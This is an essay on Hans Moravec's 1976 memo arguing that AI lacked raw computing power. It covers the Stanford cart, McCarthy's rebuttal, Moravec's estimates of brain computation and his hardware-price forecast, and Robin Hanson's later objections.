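# Hans Moravec's 1976 Memo "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence"

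## Why Moravec thought AI lacked computing power

*The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* is an unpublished memo, dated 12 May 1976, by Hans Moravec, then a graduate student at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (SAIL). Moravec argued that artificial intelligence was progressing slowly because its computers were about a million times too weak, and that falling prices could close the gap in roughly ten years. The orthodox view in the field was that AI lacked theory, not hardware. John McCarthy, who directed the laboratory and advised Moravec on his thesis, shared this view.

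### The laboratory and the cart

McCarthy developed the programming language Lisp at MIT before he moved to Stanford in 1962 and started an AI project there. In a passage that Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes, Moravec later described the original goal as a fully intelligent machine within a decade. That decade had passed by 1976. Les Earnest helped McCarthy set up the laboratory in an abandoned, half-built research building in the hills above the campus. In *SAIL Away* (1995), he describes work there on computer vision, robotics, speech recognition, theorem proving and computer music, as well as a program called Parry that answered questions as a paranoid patient might.

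They shared one computer system. It began in 1966 as a PDP-6, made by the Digital Equipment Corporation, and later grew to include a PDP-10, whose KA-10 processor ran at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second, a rough measure of computer speed). Time-sharing software divided the processor's time among many users, and Moravec estimated that each got about a tenth of the machine.

Moravec had come to Stanford to work on the cart, an electric vehicle that carried a television camera and received commands from the computer by radio. Mechanical engineers at Stanford had built it in the early 1960s to study how someone on Earth might steer a rover on the Moon. *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980) describes a history largely of breakdowns, including when he drove the cart off a ramp and spilled battery acid into the electronics. The computer was also a problem.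 An earlier student's program for following a white line had already strained the PDP-6. Moravec's own first driving program, which steered by points on the horizon, needed up to 15 seconds of KA-10 time for each lurch forward, and he considered steering this way an easy task. Avoiding obstacles was much harder. According to *Slow, risky 3D navigation (1 MIPS)*, a short note on the project, the cart stopped to compute for about ten minutes per metre and lost track of its position about every 20 metres.

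In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that simple stereo vision had quickly convinced him that the PDP-10 was hopelessly slow. If it could not handle that one function in real time, it was even further from doing the work of a whole nervous system.

The cart is mixed evidence for this, though. A faster machine would have shortened the ten-minute pauses, but it would not by itself have stopped the robot from getting lost. One version of the program judged distances by comparing views as the cart rolled forward, and it settled on a wrong answer 10 to 20 per cent of the time. The cure was an idea. Moravec was keeping some small lizards, noticed that they swayed their heads from side to side before pouncing on a fly, and built a mechanism that slid the camera sideways in the same way. (The trick worked because it supplied a lot of redundant information, and a computer has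 to process redundant information too.)

### Newtons and Einsteins

McCarthy thought that existing computers were good enough and that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs. Moravec recalled him joking that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, Guillén Torres quotes a 1978 version of the joke, in which AI needed 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects.

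McCarthy put the serious form of this view into a memorandum, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1975). He wrote that theory was advancing slowly, mainly because poor ideas about method kept people from working on the right problems. He wanted researchers to separate the "epistemological" problems from the "heuristic" ones and to start with the epistemological ones. Roughly, the epistemological problems concern what a program has to know about the world and how to represent it, and the heuristic problems concern how to search for an answer. He does not mention the speed of computers in the memorandum.

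In many AI problems, the number of possibilities multiplies with every step a program looks ahead, which was a respectable reason to think better hardware would not help much. If each step offers ten choices, a computer a million times faster can search only six steps further in the same time. McCarthy noted in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that AI researchers had known about this "combinatorial explosion" from the start. Someone who thinks of AI mainly as this kind of search will look for a better way to rule out possibilities before asking for a more powerful machine.

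McCarthy and Moravec also disagreed about the self-driving car, the cart's intended descendant. In the essay *Computer Controlled Cars*, McCarthy judged that a computer about as powerful as the PDP-10 would be fast enough to act as a chauffeur, and that writing the programs would be the hardest part. The disagreement probably came partly from their different work. McCarthy regarded vision as mainly separable from the main problem of AI, so he had little reason to draw conclusions about intelligence in general from the cart's troubles. Moravec worked on vision daily, and in a later essay, *ripples and puddles*, he granted that the idea that hardware was sufficient could seem plausible for reasoning, but called it "preposterous for sensing."

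### What octopuses and crows have in common

The memo has six parts. In the first, Moravec surveys intelligence in animals to argue that intelligence need not be as hard to build as people assume. In the second he compares computers with nervous systems, and in the third he extrapolates the price of electronics. The fourth describes a network for connecting large numbers of small processors, and the fifth describes ways to program them in parallel variants of Lisp and Algol. In the sixth, titled "Bombast", he attacks the attitudes of his own field.

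Moravec's survey of animals starts with the common ancestor of vertebrates and molluscs, something like a hydra, with a double layer of cells and a primitive net of nerves. Most molluscs are shellfish that sit still, but the cephalopods evolved large brains and image-forming eyes separately from the vertebrates. The octopus brain forms a ring around the gullet, and the optic nerve joins the back of the retina, so the eye has no blind spot. Moravec describes a Jacques Cousteau film in which an octopus finds a lobster inside a corked fishbowl. The octopus probes the bowl and retreats to its lair many times before it wraps three tentacles around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls.

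Birds are his other main example of intelligence that evolved independently of ours. Their last common ancestor with humans was a reptile that lived 300 million years ago. According to the memo, crows can recognize the number of objects in a group at a glance for groups of up to seven, compared with three or four for a person, and most birds outperform all mammals except the higher primates in some tests of higher-order learning. Birds do this kind of learning with forebrain regions that mammals lack, while mammals use the cerebral cortex. Moravec also discusses whales and dolphins, elephants, and apes, but they are more closely related to us and so are weaker evidence that intelligence evolved independently.

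A single intelligent species would be little evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve, since anyone who asks the question must belong to a lineage that succeeded, however unlikely that was. Several lineages evolved clever behaviour with differently built brains, which suggests that there are many ways to do it and that none requires extraordinary luck. But the lineages are only partly independent, because their shared ancestor already had nerve cells. Animals in these lineages can solve problems such as how to get at a lobster, but language and technology on the human scale appeared only once, which Moravec attributes mostly to culture. Much of the animal evidence also comes from anecdotes and television film.

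He then compares the sizes of nervous systems. Most animals that stay in one place need only about a hundred neurons, and slugs and worms a thousand. Fast but stereotyped behaviour, like a bee's, goes with a million, and vision that forms images takes a billion. Animals near human intelligence, he writes, all have around a hundred billion. He adds that evolution puts neurons to good use, because superfluous ones use energy, and that the circuits biologists had partly mapped, in the sea slug *Aplysia* and in the locust's flight controller, look compact and clever. This point is important because one could otherwise reply that most of a brain is padding, and that a modest computer might match the useful part.

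Moravec's ladder fits his own examples badly at the top. Flight keeps a crow's brain small, with far fewer than a hundred billion neurons, yet he ranks some birds with the highest mammals. By his figures, killer whales have brains seven times the size of ours. Moravec accepts that humans are therefore probably not the most individually intelligent animals. It seems at least as reasonable to conclude that neuron count is a crude guide to intelligence, much more useful for comparing a worm with a bee than a crow with a chimpanzee.

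### Building in stages

According to Moravec, evolution managed this without foresight by building in stages, as engineers do. To find the best assembly of parts, a designer usually has to examine a number of combinations that grows exponentially with the number of parts. If the designer instead perfects small subassemblies and then combines them, the effort grows exponentially only with the size of each stage and linearly with the number of stages, plus a small extra term for overall planning.

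Suppose a device has 30 parts and each can be one of two types. A full search covers 2^30 designs, about a billion. If the device is divided into six stages of five parts, each stage has only 32 possibilities, so searching the stages separately covers 192. Even if planning adds 2^6, or 64, the total is 256. Evolution also worked in stages, from atoms to amino acids, proteins, cells, organs and animals, and Moravec credits this with producing a technological civilisation in "only two billion years." He thinks human culture works in much the same way, but orders of magnitude faster.

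Building something in stages is a shortcut, but the result will probably use more parts than the ideal design and run less efficiently. Anyone who wants intelligence soon, rather than in its most economical form, therefore needs spare hardware. Moravec describes the same trade-off in software, where a program in interpreted Lisp is easier to write than hand-written machine code but may need 10 to 100 times as much computing.

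The argument is good, but it also partly supports the theorists. The saving in the example depends on the 30 parts dividing into six groups that one can test separately. Survival tested each stage of evolution, but someone building an AI has to know how to divide the parts. Finding those divisions is roughly what McCarthy wanted theory to do.

### With enough power, a shingle will fly

Moravec's favourite comparison is with the aeroplane. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before people managed it. He says flight is "heartbreakingly difficult" with a weak engine, citing the steam-powered aircraft of the American inventor Samuel Langley, but that a strong enough engine will make even a roof shingle fly. Engineers were best off refining their aerodynamics after they had mediocre aeroplanes to learn from, and within a few decades they had far surpassed the birds. On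 this view, AI researchers were trying to design the perfect wing from first principles because they lacked computing power, the equivalent of an engine.

The history of flight supports Moravec less than he suggests. Langley's full-sized machine of 1903 had an engine of around 50 horsepower and crashed into the Potomac twice. The Wright brothers flew the same year with about 12 horsepower, after years of glider experiments that taught them how to control an aircraft. They still needed an engine, and theirs would not have existed a few decades earlier. The case therefore supports Moravec's point about the value of experiment, but his point about power only up to a threshold.

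Moravec claimed that there were already "known brute force solutions to most AI problems", which were impractical only because computers were too weak. He did not list these solutions. McCarthy, in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), called the claim simply false.

Moravec also argued that faster computers would speed up research itself. With more power, people could try competing schemes and compare the results, whereas in 1976 they could only argue about them. Compilers could use more computation to turn easily written programs into efficient ones, which would save human labour. MACSYMA, an algebra program, could help with the theory. Each gain would improve the tools that had produced it, and so speed up the next one. Moravec expected the intermediate systems to be "inefficient kludges busily contributing to their own improvement". He expected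 the final ones to be as elegant as anything a theorist would have designed, but to arrive sooner because machines would have done more of the work.

This loop can operate even if he was wrong about brute force, and it seems to me the best part of the case.

This loop could work even if Moravec was wrong about brute force, which makes it a stronger argument than the shingle. It still needs people, or eventually programs, to come up with schemes worth comparing.

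None of this establishes that computing power was what AI lacked. Animals show that intelligence is physically possible, which McCarthy accepted. He based his own confidence in AI partly on the principle that intelligence is a mechanism and that a computer can implement any mechanism people understand. But an octopus has both a large brain and wiring that evolution shaped over a very long time, so its ability to open a fishbowl does not show which of the two the programs of 1976 lacked more.

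### "Bombast"

In the last part of the memo, Moravec asks why so few people talked about such an obvious shortage of computing power. He says that many early researchers suspected their machines were too small, but hoped that clever mathematics and better technology would soon make up the difference. When results stayed "embarrassingly sparse", they avoided discussing their suspicion. He blames wishful thinking, a feeling that nothing could be done anyway, and fear that AI would look impractical and lose its funding.

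Moravec also blamed snobbery. He thought many of the most influential people in AI wanted it to resemble theoretical physics: they would discover a few laws of intelligence, and the engineering would then be trivial. In his view, they looked down on the idea that the problems were ones of scale and complexity, which small improvements and occasional insights could solve. He asked where space travel would be if Robert Goddard and Wernher von Braun had looked for universal laws of rocket construction before building any rockets. He wanted AI researchers to experiment more and demand bigger computers, as physicists, aeronautical engineers and meteorologists did.

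The worry about money had some basis. Britain's main funder of university science had recently commissioned the survey by James Lighthill that McCarthy reviewed, and Lighthill had harshly criticised the field. But fear for funding does not explain McCarthy's own position well. He left out hardware because he did not think it was the obstacle. In the 1975 memorandum on what the US defence research agency ARPA should know before setting policy, he wrote that progress in theory had been disappointingly slow and that nobody could define a programme likely to produce high general intelligence by a given date. A man trying to protect his grants would probably not have written that.

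Moravec says that computers had improved by a factor of ten every five years since the early days of AI, which comes to a factor of 10,000 over two decades. This is a problem for his argument, because if AI lacked computing power, an increase that large should have produced more than sparse results. He has two possible answers. One is that AI researchers did not get the benefit. In his 2004 recollection, the machines available to them had stayed at 1 MIPS for decades while the price of that much computing fell. The other is that the original shortfall was so large that even a 10,000-fold increase left computers far short of what AI needed. To support this second answer, he needed an estimate of the shortfall.

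## The million-fold gap and the ten-year forecast

Moravec estimated the shortfall in computing power in two ways. He compared the KA-10 first with human vision, which he knew from his own work, and then with the whole nervous system, using a measure he adapted from information theory. Both comparisons gave a gap of a factor of about a million. He then used the falling price of electronics to predict when a million dollars would buy enough computing power to close the gap.

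### The estimate from vision

Moravec measured visual processing in simple operators. A simple operator is one elementary step of image processing, such as edge detection, applied across a whole picture. Neurons near the retina perform such steps. Moravec assumed that the visual cortex computes just as intensively, with each layer producing a more abstract version of the picture. The cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one operator, so he estimated that it applies a thousand operators to each picture. The optic nerve has a million fibres, which he treated as a million pixels, and the eye handles about ten images a second. By this estimate, human vision applies 10,000 operators (1,000 × 10) to million-pixel pictures every second.

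On the KA-10, a tightly coded filter that subtracts the local average from each pixel took at least 10 seconds for a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. A million pixels is about 16 times as many, so the same filter would take 160 seconds. The computer could apply 1/160 of an operator per second and the brain 10,000, which makes the brain about 1.6 million times faster.

Moravec then divided this figure by ten, because a program may not need to apply every operator to every part of every picture, and a general-purpose computer can skip the unnecessary work. He didn't explain why he chose ten. He rounded the result down to 100,000 KA-10s for vision alone. A chart in *Intelligent Machines* (Moravec, 1977), a reworking of the memo, puts human vision at roughly a tenth of the whole nervous system, which brings the total back to about a million KA-10s.

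The thousand layers are the weakest part of the estimate. Biologists had mostly studied the stages near the retina, and if deeper parts of the cortex do something other than filter whole pictures, their thickness is a poor measure of how much computing they do. The estimate also depends on the computer program. Ten seconds on a machine that executes a million instructions a second comes to about 150 instructions per pixel, and a more efficient filter would shrink the gap in proportion.

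### The estimate from information

Moravec also wanted a measure that would apply to any system, whatever its parts. A rock does little computing, he reasoned, because anyone can predict what it will do next, while something that computes heavily changes state in complicated and unexpected ways. He therefore measured how uncertain the next state is, in bits, and divided by the time the change takes. He called the result compute power:

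CP = Σ −pᵢ log₂(pᵢ) / tᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the system moves next to state i, tᵢ is the time this takes, and the sum covers every state it could move to. If there are N equally likely next states and each change takes time t, the formula reduces to log₂(N)/t. For example, a device that moves once a second to one of eight equally likely states has a compute power of 3 bits per second.

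Under this definition, a completely predictable system has no compute power, and predictability depends on the observer. Moravec's example was a display that flashes 1, 2, 3, 4, which is dull to an adult but might be informative to a small child. A computer running a known program on known data is also predictable, so to score the KA-10, Moravec had to treat the next instruction as unknown. His figure therefore describes the range of what the machine could do more than the work it does on any particular problem.

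In one microsecond, the KA-10 could execute one of 2^5 instructions, using one of 2^4 accumulators (fast storage locations in the processor) and one of 2^18 memory locations. That makes 2^27 possibilities, or 27 bits, per microsecond, or 27 million bits per second. But many sequences of instructions have the same outcome, often because their order does not matter. Moravec assumed that order never matters and divided the number of possible outcomes after one second by the number of ways to order a million instructions. This removed 18.5 million bits, leaving 8.5 million bits per second. With disks included, he put the limit at about 10 million bits per second.

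Moravec assumed that the brain's processing happens in neurons and their connections, not in molecules inside the cells, and that the brain uses its neurons efficiently. He also assumed that it has 40 billion neurons, each of which is either firing or not firing and can change once a millisecond. If every neuron can change independently, the brain has 2^(40 billion) possible next states, which amounts to 40 billion bits per millisecond, or 40 trillion bits per second. This rate is 1.5 million times the KA-10's raw figure and 4.7 million times its reduced figure. Moravec summarised the gap as "about a million".

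Moravec noted that his comparison counted every possible combination of switching neurons in the brain, but only the changes that a program could make in the computer. If the KA-10 had 100,000 devices that could each switch in 100 nanoseconds, rewiring them for each task could yield a trillion bits per second, which is within a factor of 40 of the brain. In the 1977 version, Moravec added that one rewired PDP-10 might even be enough for the vision task.

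Moravec could reasonably defend counting this way, because nobody could rewire a computer for every new problem, so researchers could use only the power that programs could reach. But by the same reasoning, he should have discounted the brain's figure, because its neurons do not switch freely every millisecond. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for example, uses a rate of about one signal per second at each synapse, the junction between two neurons. A neuron that fires in one millisecond out of a thousand contributes about 0.011 bits per millisecond to Moravec's formula, instead of 1. Forty billion such neurons total less than half a trillion bits per second, which is below the figure for the rewired KA-10.

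That absurd result suggests that the measure leaves out something important, and synapses are the obvious candidate. According to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), the human cortex has between 10^14 and 10^15 of them, thousands for every neuron, and each can change how strongly one cell affects another. Moravec's formula counts only whether neurons fire. The vision estimate is cruder in some ways, but it at least compares how long a brain and a computer take to do similar work.

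### Later estimates of the brain

Moravec continued to prefer scaling up from vision. By 1998 he had raised his estimate for a whole brain to 100 million MIPS, based on the retina. *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) collects comments by Robin Hanson and others, with Moravec's replies. In it, Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote a roadmap for emulating brains on computers, questioned the use of the retina. He wrote that it is highly optimised, fairly uniform in structure, and has to be flat to work, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more. By his figures, the brain also has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so Moravec's estimate might be ten or a hundred times too low.

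Sandberg offered a rough alternative estimate. He grouped the cells of the cortex into about 100 million columns, each linked to around 1 per cent of the others, which gives 10^14 links. At 100 signals a second per link and one instruction per signal, the total is 10^16 instructions a second, or 10 billion MIPS.

Moravec replied that volume was a better guide than the number of neurons, because evolution can use two small neurons about as easily as one large one. He accepted that the retina might be untypical, but thought the error could go either way. The retina has to be thin and transparent, so it may have evolved unusually efficient circuits, or the rest of the brain, without that constraint, may have evolved better ones. He also rejected Sandberg's method of counting signals, arguing that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it." This is a good objection,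 but it applies equally to his own 1976 information estimate.

Moravec's neuron count is a minor problem. His 40 billion was low and inconsistent with the hundred billion he gave earlier in the memo for animals of near-human intelligence. The usual modern figure is 86 billion, but Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a study of only four male brains. Five female brains in a similar study averaged 67 billion. Goriely calculated that the two studies together support an average between 61 and 99 billion. Even 99 billion would increase Moravec's result by only a factor of 2.5.

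A larger uncertainty is how much computing each neuron does. Carlsmith, then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. He measured computing in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition. He concluded that, with the right software, 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 was less than 10 per cent.

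Carlsmith relied mainly on estimates of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms, which ranged from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how detailed the model has to be. If modeling whether a neuron fires takes one very simple operation every 10 milliseconds, modeling all the neurons takes about 10^13 FLOP/s. A standard model of electrical spikes raises this to 10^15, and one that tracks currents through the cell membrane raises it to 10^17. Like Sandberg, Carlsmith gave less weight to scaling up from the retina, since the retina may differ from the rest of the brain.

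Newer papers have not narrowed the range much. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 10^16 and notes that the question has no canonical answer. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a range of 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18, and 6.24 × 10^18 by another method. The first range assumes, much as Moravec did, that neurons fire at their maximum rate of 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, so it probably overstates what a brain normally does.

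Reproducing the inner workings of a brain could take far more computing power than matching its abilities. In *Brain performance in FLOPS*, AI Impacts quotes figures from the 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that range from 10^18 FLOPS for a network of spiking neurons to 10^25 FLOPS for a simulation that includes the cells' chemistry.

A million KA-10s would execute 10^12 instructions a second. If one instruction roughly equals one floating-point operation, this rate is a tenth of the low end of Carlsmith's range and a thousandth of his central figure. The memo's gap of a million was therefore probably too small, and a billion is a better guess.

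### How Moravec arrived at 1986

Moravec plotted the price of a transistor from $100 in 1951 to $10 in 1957, $1 in 1960 and 8 cents in 1965. By 1976, a pocket calculator cost $5, or about a twentieth of a cent per transistor. The price per transistor had fallen 200,000-fold in 25 years, or tenfold about every 4.7 years. Moravec's rule was a tenfold improvement every five years, including gains in speed and reliability. The small computers on his chart fell in price a little more slowly, from $100,000 for an IBM 1620 in 1962 to $1,000 for a PDP-11 in 1974, or tenfold every six years.

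Moravec forecast that the cost of computing would fall a hundredfold over the next five years, then by the usual tenfold over the five after that. He thought prices dropped sharply whenever electronics became cheap enough for a mass market, because manufacturers then competed harder and produced in larger volumes. This had happened with transistor radios and was happening with calculators and digital watches. Microprocessors were about to reach a mass market too, in washing machines, televisions and cars.

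His own figures only partly support a hundredfold fall in five years. Transistors became 125 times cheaper in the eight years from 1957 to 1965. The price of a four-function calculator fell from $200 in 1970 to $5 in 1976, a factor of 40 in six years. Both falls were faster than his usual rate but slower than the one he predicted.

Moravec started with the LSI-11, a small 16-bit processor that sold with a little memory for under $500 in large quantities. Another $500 of memory would make it a $1,000 machine that he considered "somewhat less powerful than the KA-10," a system that had cost about half a million dollars new. A million dollars would therefore buy a thousand such machines in 1976. He needed the equivalent of a million, so prices had to fall by a factor of 1,000.

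| Year | Machines for $1 million, Moravec's forecast | Machines for $1 million, usual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1981 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1986 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| 1991 | — | 1,000,000 |

At the usual rate of price decline, Moravec's forecast would have been 1991. He expected microprocessors to make prices fall further, which brought the date forward five years to 1986. An error in estimating the brain's computing power would also move the date, by five years for each factor of ten in the gap at the usual rate. Carlsmith's central figure makes the gap a thousand times larger, which would have moved the forecast from 1986 to about 2001. As long as prices keep falling exponentially, errors in the size of the gap have a fairly small effect on the date.

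The forecast also depended on counting many small machines as one large one. Moravec expected the million dollars to buy fewer, faster processors in practice, perhaps a thousand. They would still have to work together on the same problem.

### Connecting a thousand processors

Moravec considered having all the processors share one memory, but thought that a memory with thousands of connections would cost much more than the processors. He proposed instead that the processors send each other messages through a sorting network, based on a design that K. E. Batcher had published in 1968. A sorting network consists of many small comparators. Each takes in two numbers and sends the smaller out on one wire and the larger on another. With the right wiring, numbers that enter in any order come out sorted.

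In Moravec's design, all the processors send a message at the same moment. Each message carries its destination address, a priority and its sender's address. The network sorts the messages by destination, puts the most urgent one for each destination at the front of its group, and then inserts a blank message ahead of each group. Each blank swaps contents with the urgent message behind it. Another round of sorting delivers the filled blanks to their destinations and returns the original messages to their senders. A sender gets back an empty message if delivery succeeded, or its own data if a more urgent message took priority.

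For 1,024 processors, the network would need 4,224 chips, about four per processor. Messages would pass through 110 comparators and arrive in two microseconds if the wires carried 100 million bits per second, or in one microsecond at twice that speed. At the lower speed, a new wave of messages could start every 0.7 microseconds. The number of chips per processor would grow slowly, reaching only about 13 for a million processors.

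Moravec sketched a parallel version of Lisp to use all this hardware. When a processor has to evaluate a function with three arguments, it sends each argument to a different free processor. Once it has the three values, it passes them with the body of the function to another free processor, which does the same with any functions inside. A function that calls itself several times, as in a search through possible chess moves, quickly spreads across the whole machine. He removed the Lisp operations that alter existing lists, so a processor's copies of data from elsewhere would stay accurate. He also sketched a version of Algol in which a vertical bar between two statements means they can run at the same time.

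The lists would be scattered across the processors' memories, so reading an item might require a message and a reply, each taking two microseconds. A KA-10 executed only four instructions in that time. But a thousand processors could reach human equivalence only if each was about a thousand times faster than a KA-10, and a processor that fast could execute some 4,000 instructions while waiting for one item. Moravec proposed storing copies of frequently used data locally and having each processor switch to another job while it waited. These remedies would help only if programs reused enough data and had enough other work to do. He called the software designs "only partly baked" and thought that building a moderate-sized machine would be the best way to improve them.

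Moravec later ran into this problem himself when he tried to run a robot mapping program in 1992 on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors, as he described in his replies to Hanson. Communication delays kept the program to about 40 MIPS, only twice the speed of the computer on his desk. The Connection Machine linked its processors in a grid, which suited his program badly, so this was not a test of his 1976 network. But communication still constrains computing at the scale of a brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, identify memory capacity and the bandwidth between processors, not raw processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks in simulating mammalian brains.

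## Objections, rewritings and rediscovery

McCarthy responded within weeks with *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, about a page long and in a file dated 29 May 1976. He doubted that the field's current ideas would produce human-level intelligence or vision even on computers a billion times as powerful, which was a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He still thought existing computers were powerful enough for human-level intelligence, if well programmed, and "perhaps" for human-level vision.

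McCarthy then conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include" Moravec's million-fold increase. This is consistent with the rest of his view, since a faster computer might be neither strictly necessary nor sufficient and still save years by letting people get results from clumsier programs. But McCarthy had granted much of Moravec's argument, because Moravec wanted AI soon and did not much care whether it ran on the smallest possible machine.

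Several of McCarthy's comments concern the animals. He called it a fallacy to recommend neural nets because animals have them, since engineers can build things that evolution cannot reach. He added that he might have misunderstood and Moravec might only be comparing nerves with hormones. Moravec was indeed making that comparison. He wrote that nerve signals are more localised than hormones, so the same volume of tissue can carry a greater variety of signals. McCarthy also wanted evidence that squid communicate with their light displays, and thought that humans are probably the most intelligent individual animals.

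McCarthy's comment on the "only two billion years" that evolution took is more important. He suspected that most of this time went on the lower levels, perhaps on single cells that had not yet evolved sex. If so, the total is little evidence of how hard it is to evolve a brain. A timeline in Moravec's 1977 essay supports McCarthy here. It puts the first cells 3.6 billion years ago and the first neurons one billion years ago, so evolution took much longer to get from cells to neurons than from neurons to people. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a brain, but only if they already have parts as good as living cells.

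### Forty-four hours for one picture

McCarthy's best objection used Moravec's own arithmetic. At a thousand operators per picture and 160 seconds per operator, the KA-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to process a million-pixel picture fully. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The KL-10, a newer PDP-10 about five times as fast, would need 32,000 seconds, or just under nine hours, so anyone who knew a brute-force solution to vision could run it overnight and show people the result.

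McCarthy also wanted a bigger discount for the operators that a program could skip. Moravec's rounding had turned his own factor of ten into 16, and McCarthy used that number. Even the discount Moravec allowed would cut the KL-10's time to about 33 minutes.

These times assume that the program has the computer to itself, and a user with a tenth of the KA-10 would have waited more than 18 days for one picture. Moravec had also added the condition that the computer could store a million-pixel picture. A determined laboratory could probably have got around both problems for a single demonstration, but nobody knew which thousand operators to apply or what to do with the results. Moravec had estimated how much computing a solution would need without having the solution. For vision, at least, McCarthy was right that there was no "known" brute-force method.

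Speed still affects how quickly people can find a method. In *Intelligent Machines*, Moravec wrote that his cart program needed several minutes of computing for each frame. He often had to process tens of frames before he could tell whether a change had helped, so one test took hours. Many of his ideas for improving the program would have made it 10 or 100 times slower, so a test would have taken days or weeks. One idea was to take pictures more often than every two feet. He was almost certain that this would help, and it needed very little extra programming, but he could not reasonably try it.

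This passage answers part of McCarthy's objection, though Moravec did not present it as a reply. At 44 hours a picture, a test on ten pictures would occupy the whole KA-10 for 18 days, so a researcher could try about 20 ideas a year. The KL-10 would raise this to about 100. That is fast enough to demonstrate a finished program but very slow for developing one. Moravec should therefore have argued only that slow computers stopped people from finding solutions, and dropped the claim that solutions were known.

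### From memo to magazine

Moravec kept the sentence about known brute-force solutions word for word in both *Intelligent Machines* and the popular version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976), which is dated 21 July, ten weeks after the memo. *Intelligent Machines* combines that essay with the memo. The argument about AI went to readers of science fiction, while computer engineers got the work on networks. According to *PUBLICATIONS*, Moravec's own list of his work, the science-fiction magazine *Analog* published the popular essay in February 1979, and *IEEE Transactions on Computers* published a four-page paper on connecting computers with sorting networks that October. A chapter called "The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine" followed in 1982, in a paperback anthology edited by the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle.

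Moravec softened other claims. In the memo, he wrote that the examples of animal intelligence "should give us great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order", but in the 1977 essay he expected it to take about as long as other technological accomplishments. He also changed his statement that humans are "probably not" the most individually intelligent animals to "perhaps not". He stated the shortfall more narrowly, writing that computers were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow for the things that humans are specially wired to do. McCarthy's comments may have prompted some of these changes. Moravec thanked him in both versions but did not say which changes came from whom.

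One new argument resembles McCarthy's point about evolution and design. Moravec wrote that we should not expect to find anything in nature that is too difficult for our technology to build, so anything that evolved cannot be impossibly hard to design. McCarthy had said that engineers can build things that evolution cannot. Moravec needed the converse, that engineers can build whatever evolution can, and both claims could be true. But showing that something is "not impossibly difficult" to design only weakly supports a ten-year forecast.

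The essay's chess example is better evidence about computing power than its example of a flying shingle, because it shows an AI program doing well on faster hardware. In March 1977 a chess program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open against expert players. It ran on a computer about 20 times as fast as those used by earlier chess programs, although Moravec did not separate the effect of the speed from that of improvements to the program.

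He also added a chart that ranks animals and computers on one scale of computing power. A living sponge ranks above a pocket calculator, a slug below the KA-10, and a bee between two of the largest scientific computers of the day. The essay replaces the memo's ending, "Bombast", with a discussion of the future, in which intelligent machines complete a revolution in the nature of life, and technological evolution may replace evolution based on DNA.

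### Robin Hanson's questions

Moravec (1998) was still making the argument two decades later in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, where he wrote that AI tends to improve at the same pace as researchers get faster hardware. The economist Robin Hanson asked him which researchers he meant. If progress depended on the typical researcher's computer, a funder could speed it up by sacking most of the field and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depended on the best computer that any AI researcher had, Moravec needed to show how fast those machines had been between 1960 and 1990, and he had only given figures for ordinary computers.

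Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for supercomputers. Even the few millions spent on AI over decades would not have bought a serious one and kept it running, and most such machines went to nuclear weapons laboratories and codebreakers. Chess programs got time on some of these machines only while the manufacturers were testing them before delivery. As a second, minor reason, he said that McCarthy and others did not believe more power was necessary and passed this attitude on to generations of students. This account omits McCarthy's 1976 concession. It also differs from "Bombast", where Moravec had mostly blamed his colleagues' attitudes.

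A supercomputer would not have closed the gap anyway. Moravec thought he needed a machine a million times as fast as a KA-10. By the figures in the 1977 essay, the largest scientific computers were about 100 times as fast and cost around $10 million.

To answer the question about sacking people, he made a small model. He assumed that AI needs 100 million MIPS, that a workstation starts at 100 MIPS, and that the cost of computing halves every year. With 1,000 researchers, each with a workstation, full AI arrives in year 20. If 500 researchers share the same hardware budget, it could arrive in year 19, and with 125 it could arrive in year 17. Ten researchers with a supercomputer each would have enough power in year 14. (He left the saved salaries unspent, so he slightly understated the gain.) But he did not think ten people could do enough trial and error in 14 years, however good they were.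 Hanson replied that the model also needed to include the number of trials required and how researchers and computers combine to produce them. He noted that if adding researchers never made each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

I think Hanson had the stronger argument. By saying that ten researchers with enough computing power would probably fail, Moravec accepted that the pace of progress also depends on how many ideas people can try. That fits the memo's case for experiments quite well, but not a simple rule that AI keeps pace with hardware.

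Hanson's other objection was that Moravec had picked favourable examples. Progress had followed computer speed in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. But many AI researchers had avoided those subjects because they thought slow processors limited progress there. They had chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. If they were right, a faster computer would help little with those problems, and the record in chess did not show otherwise.

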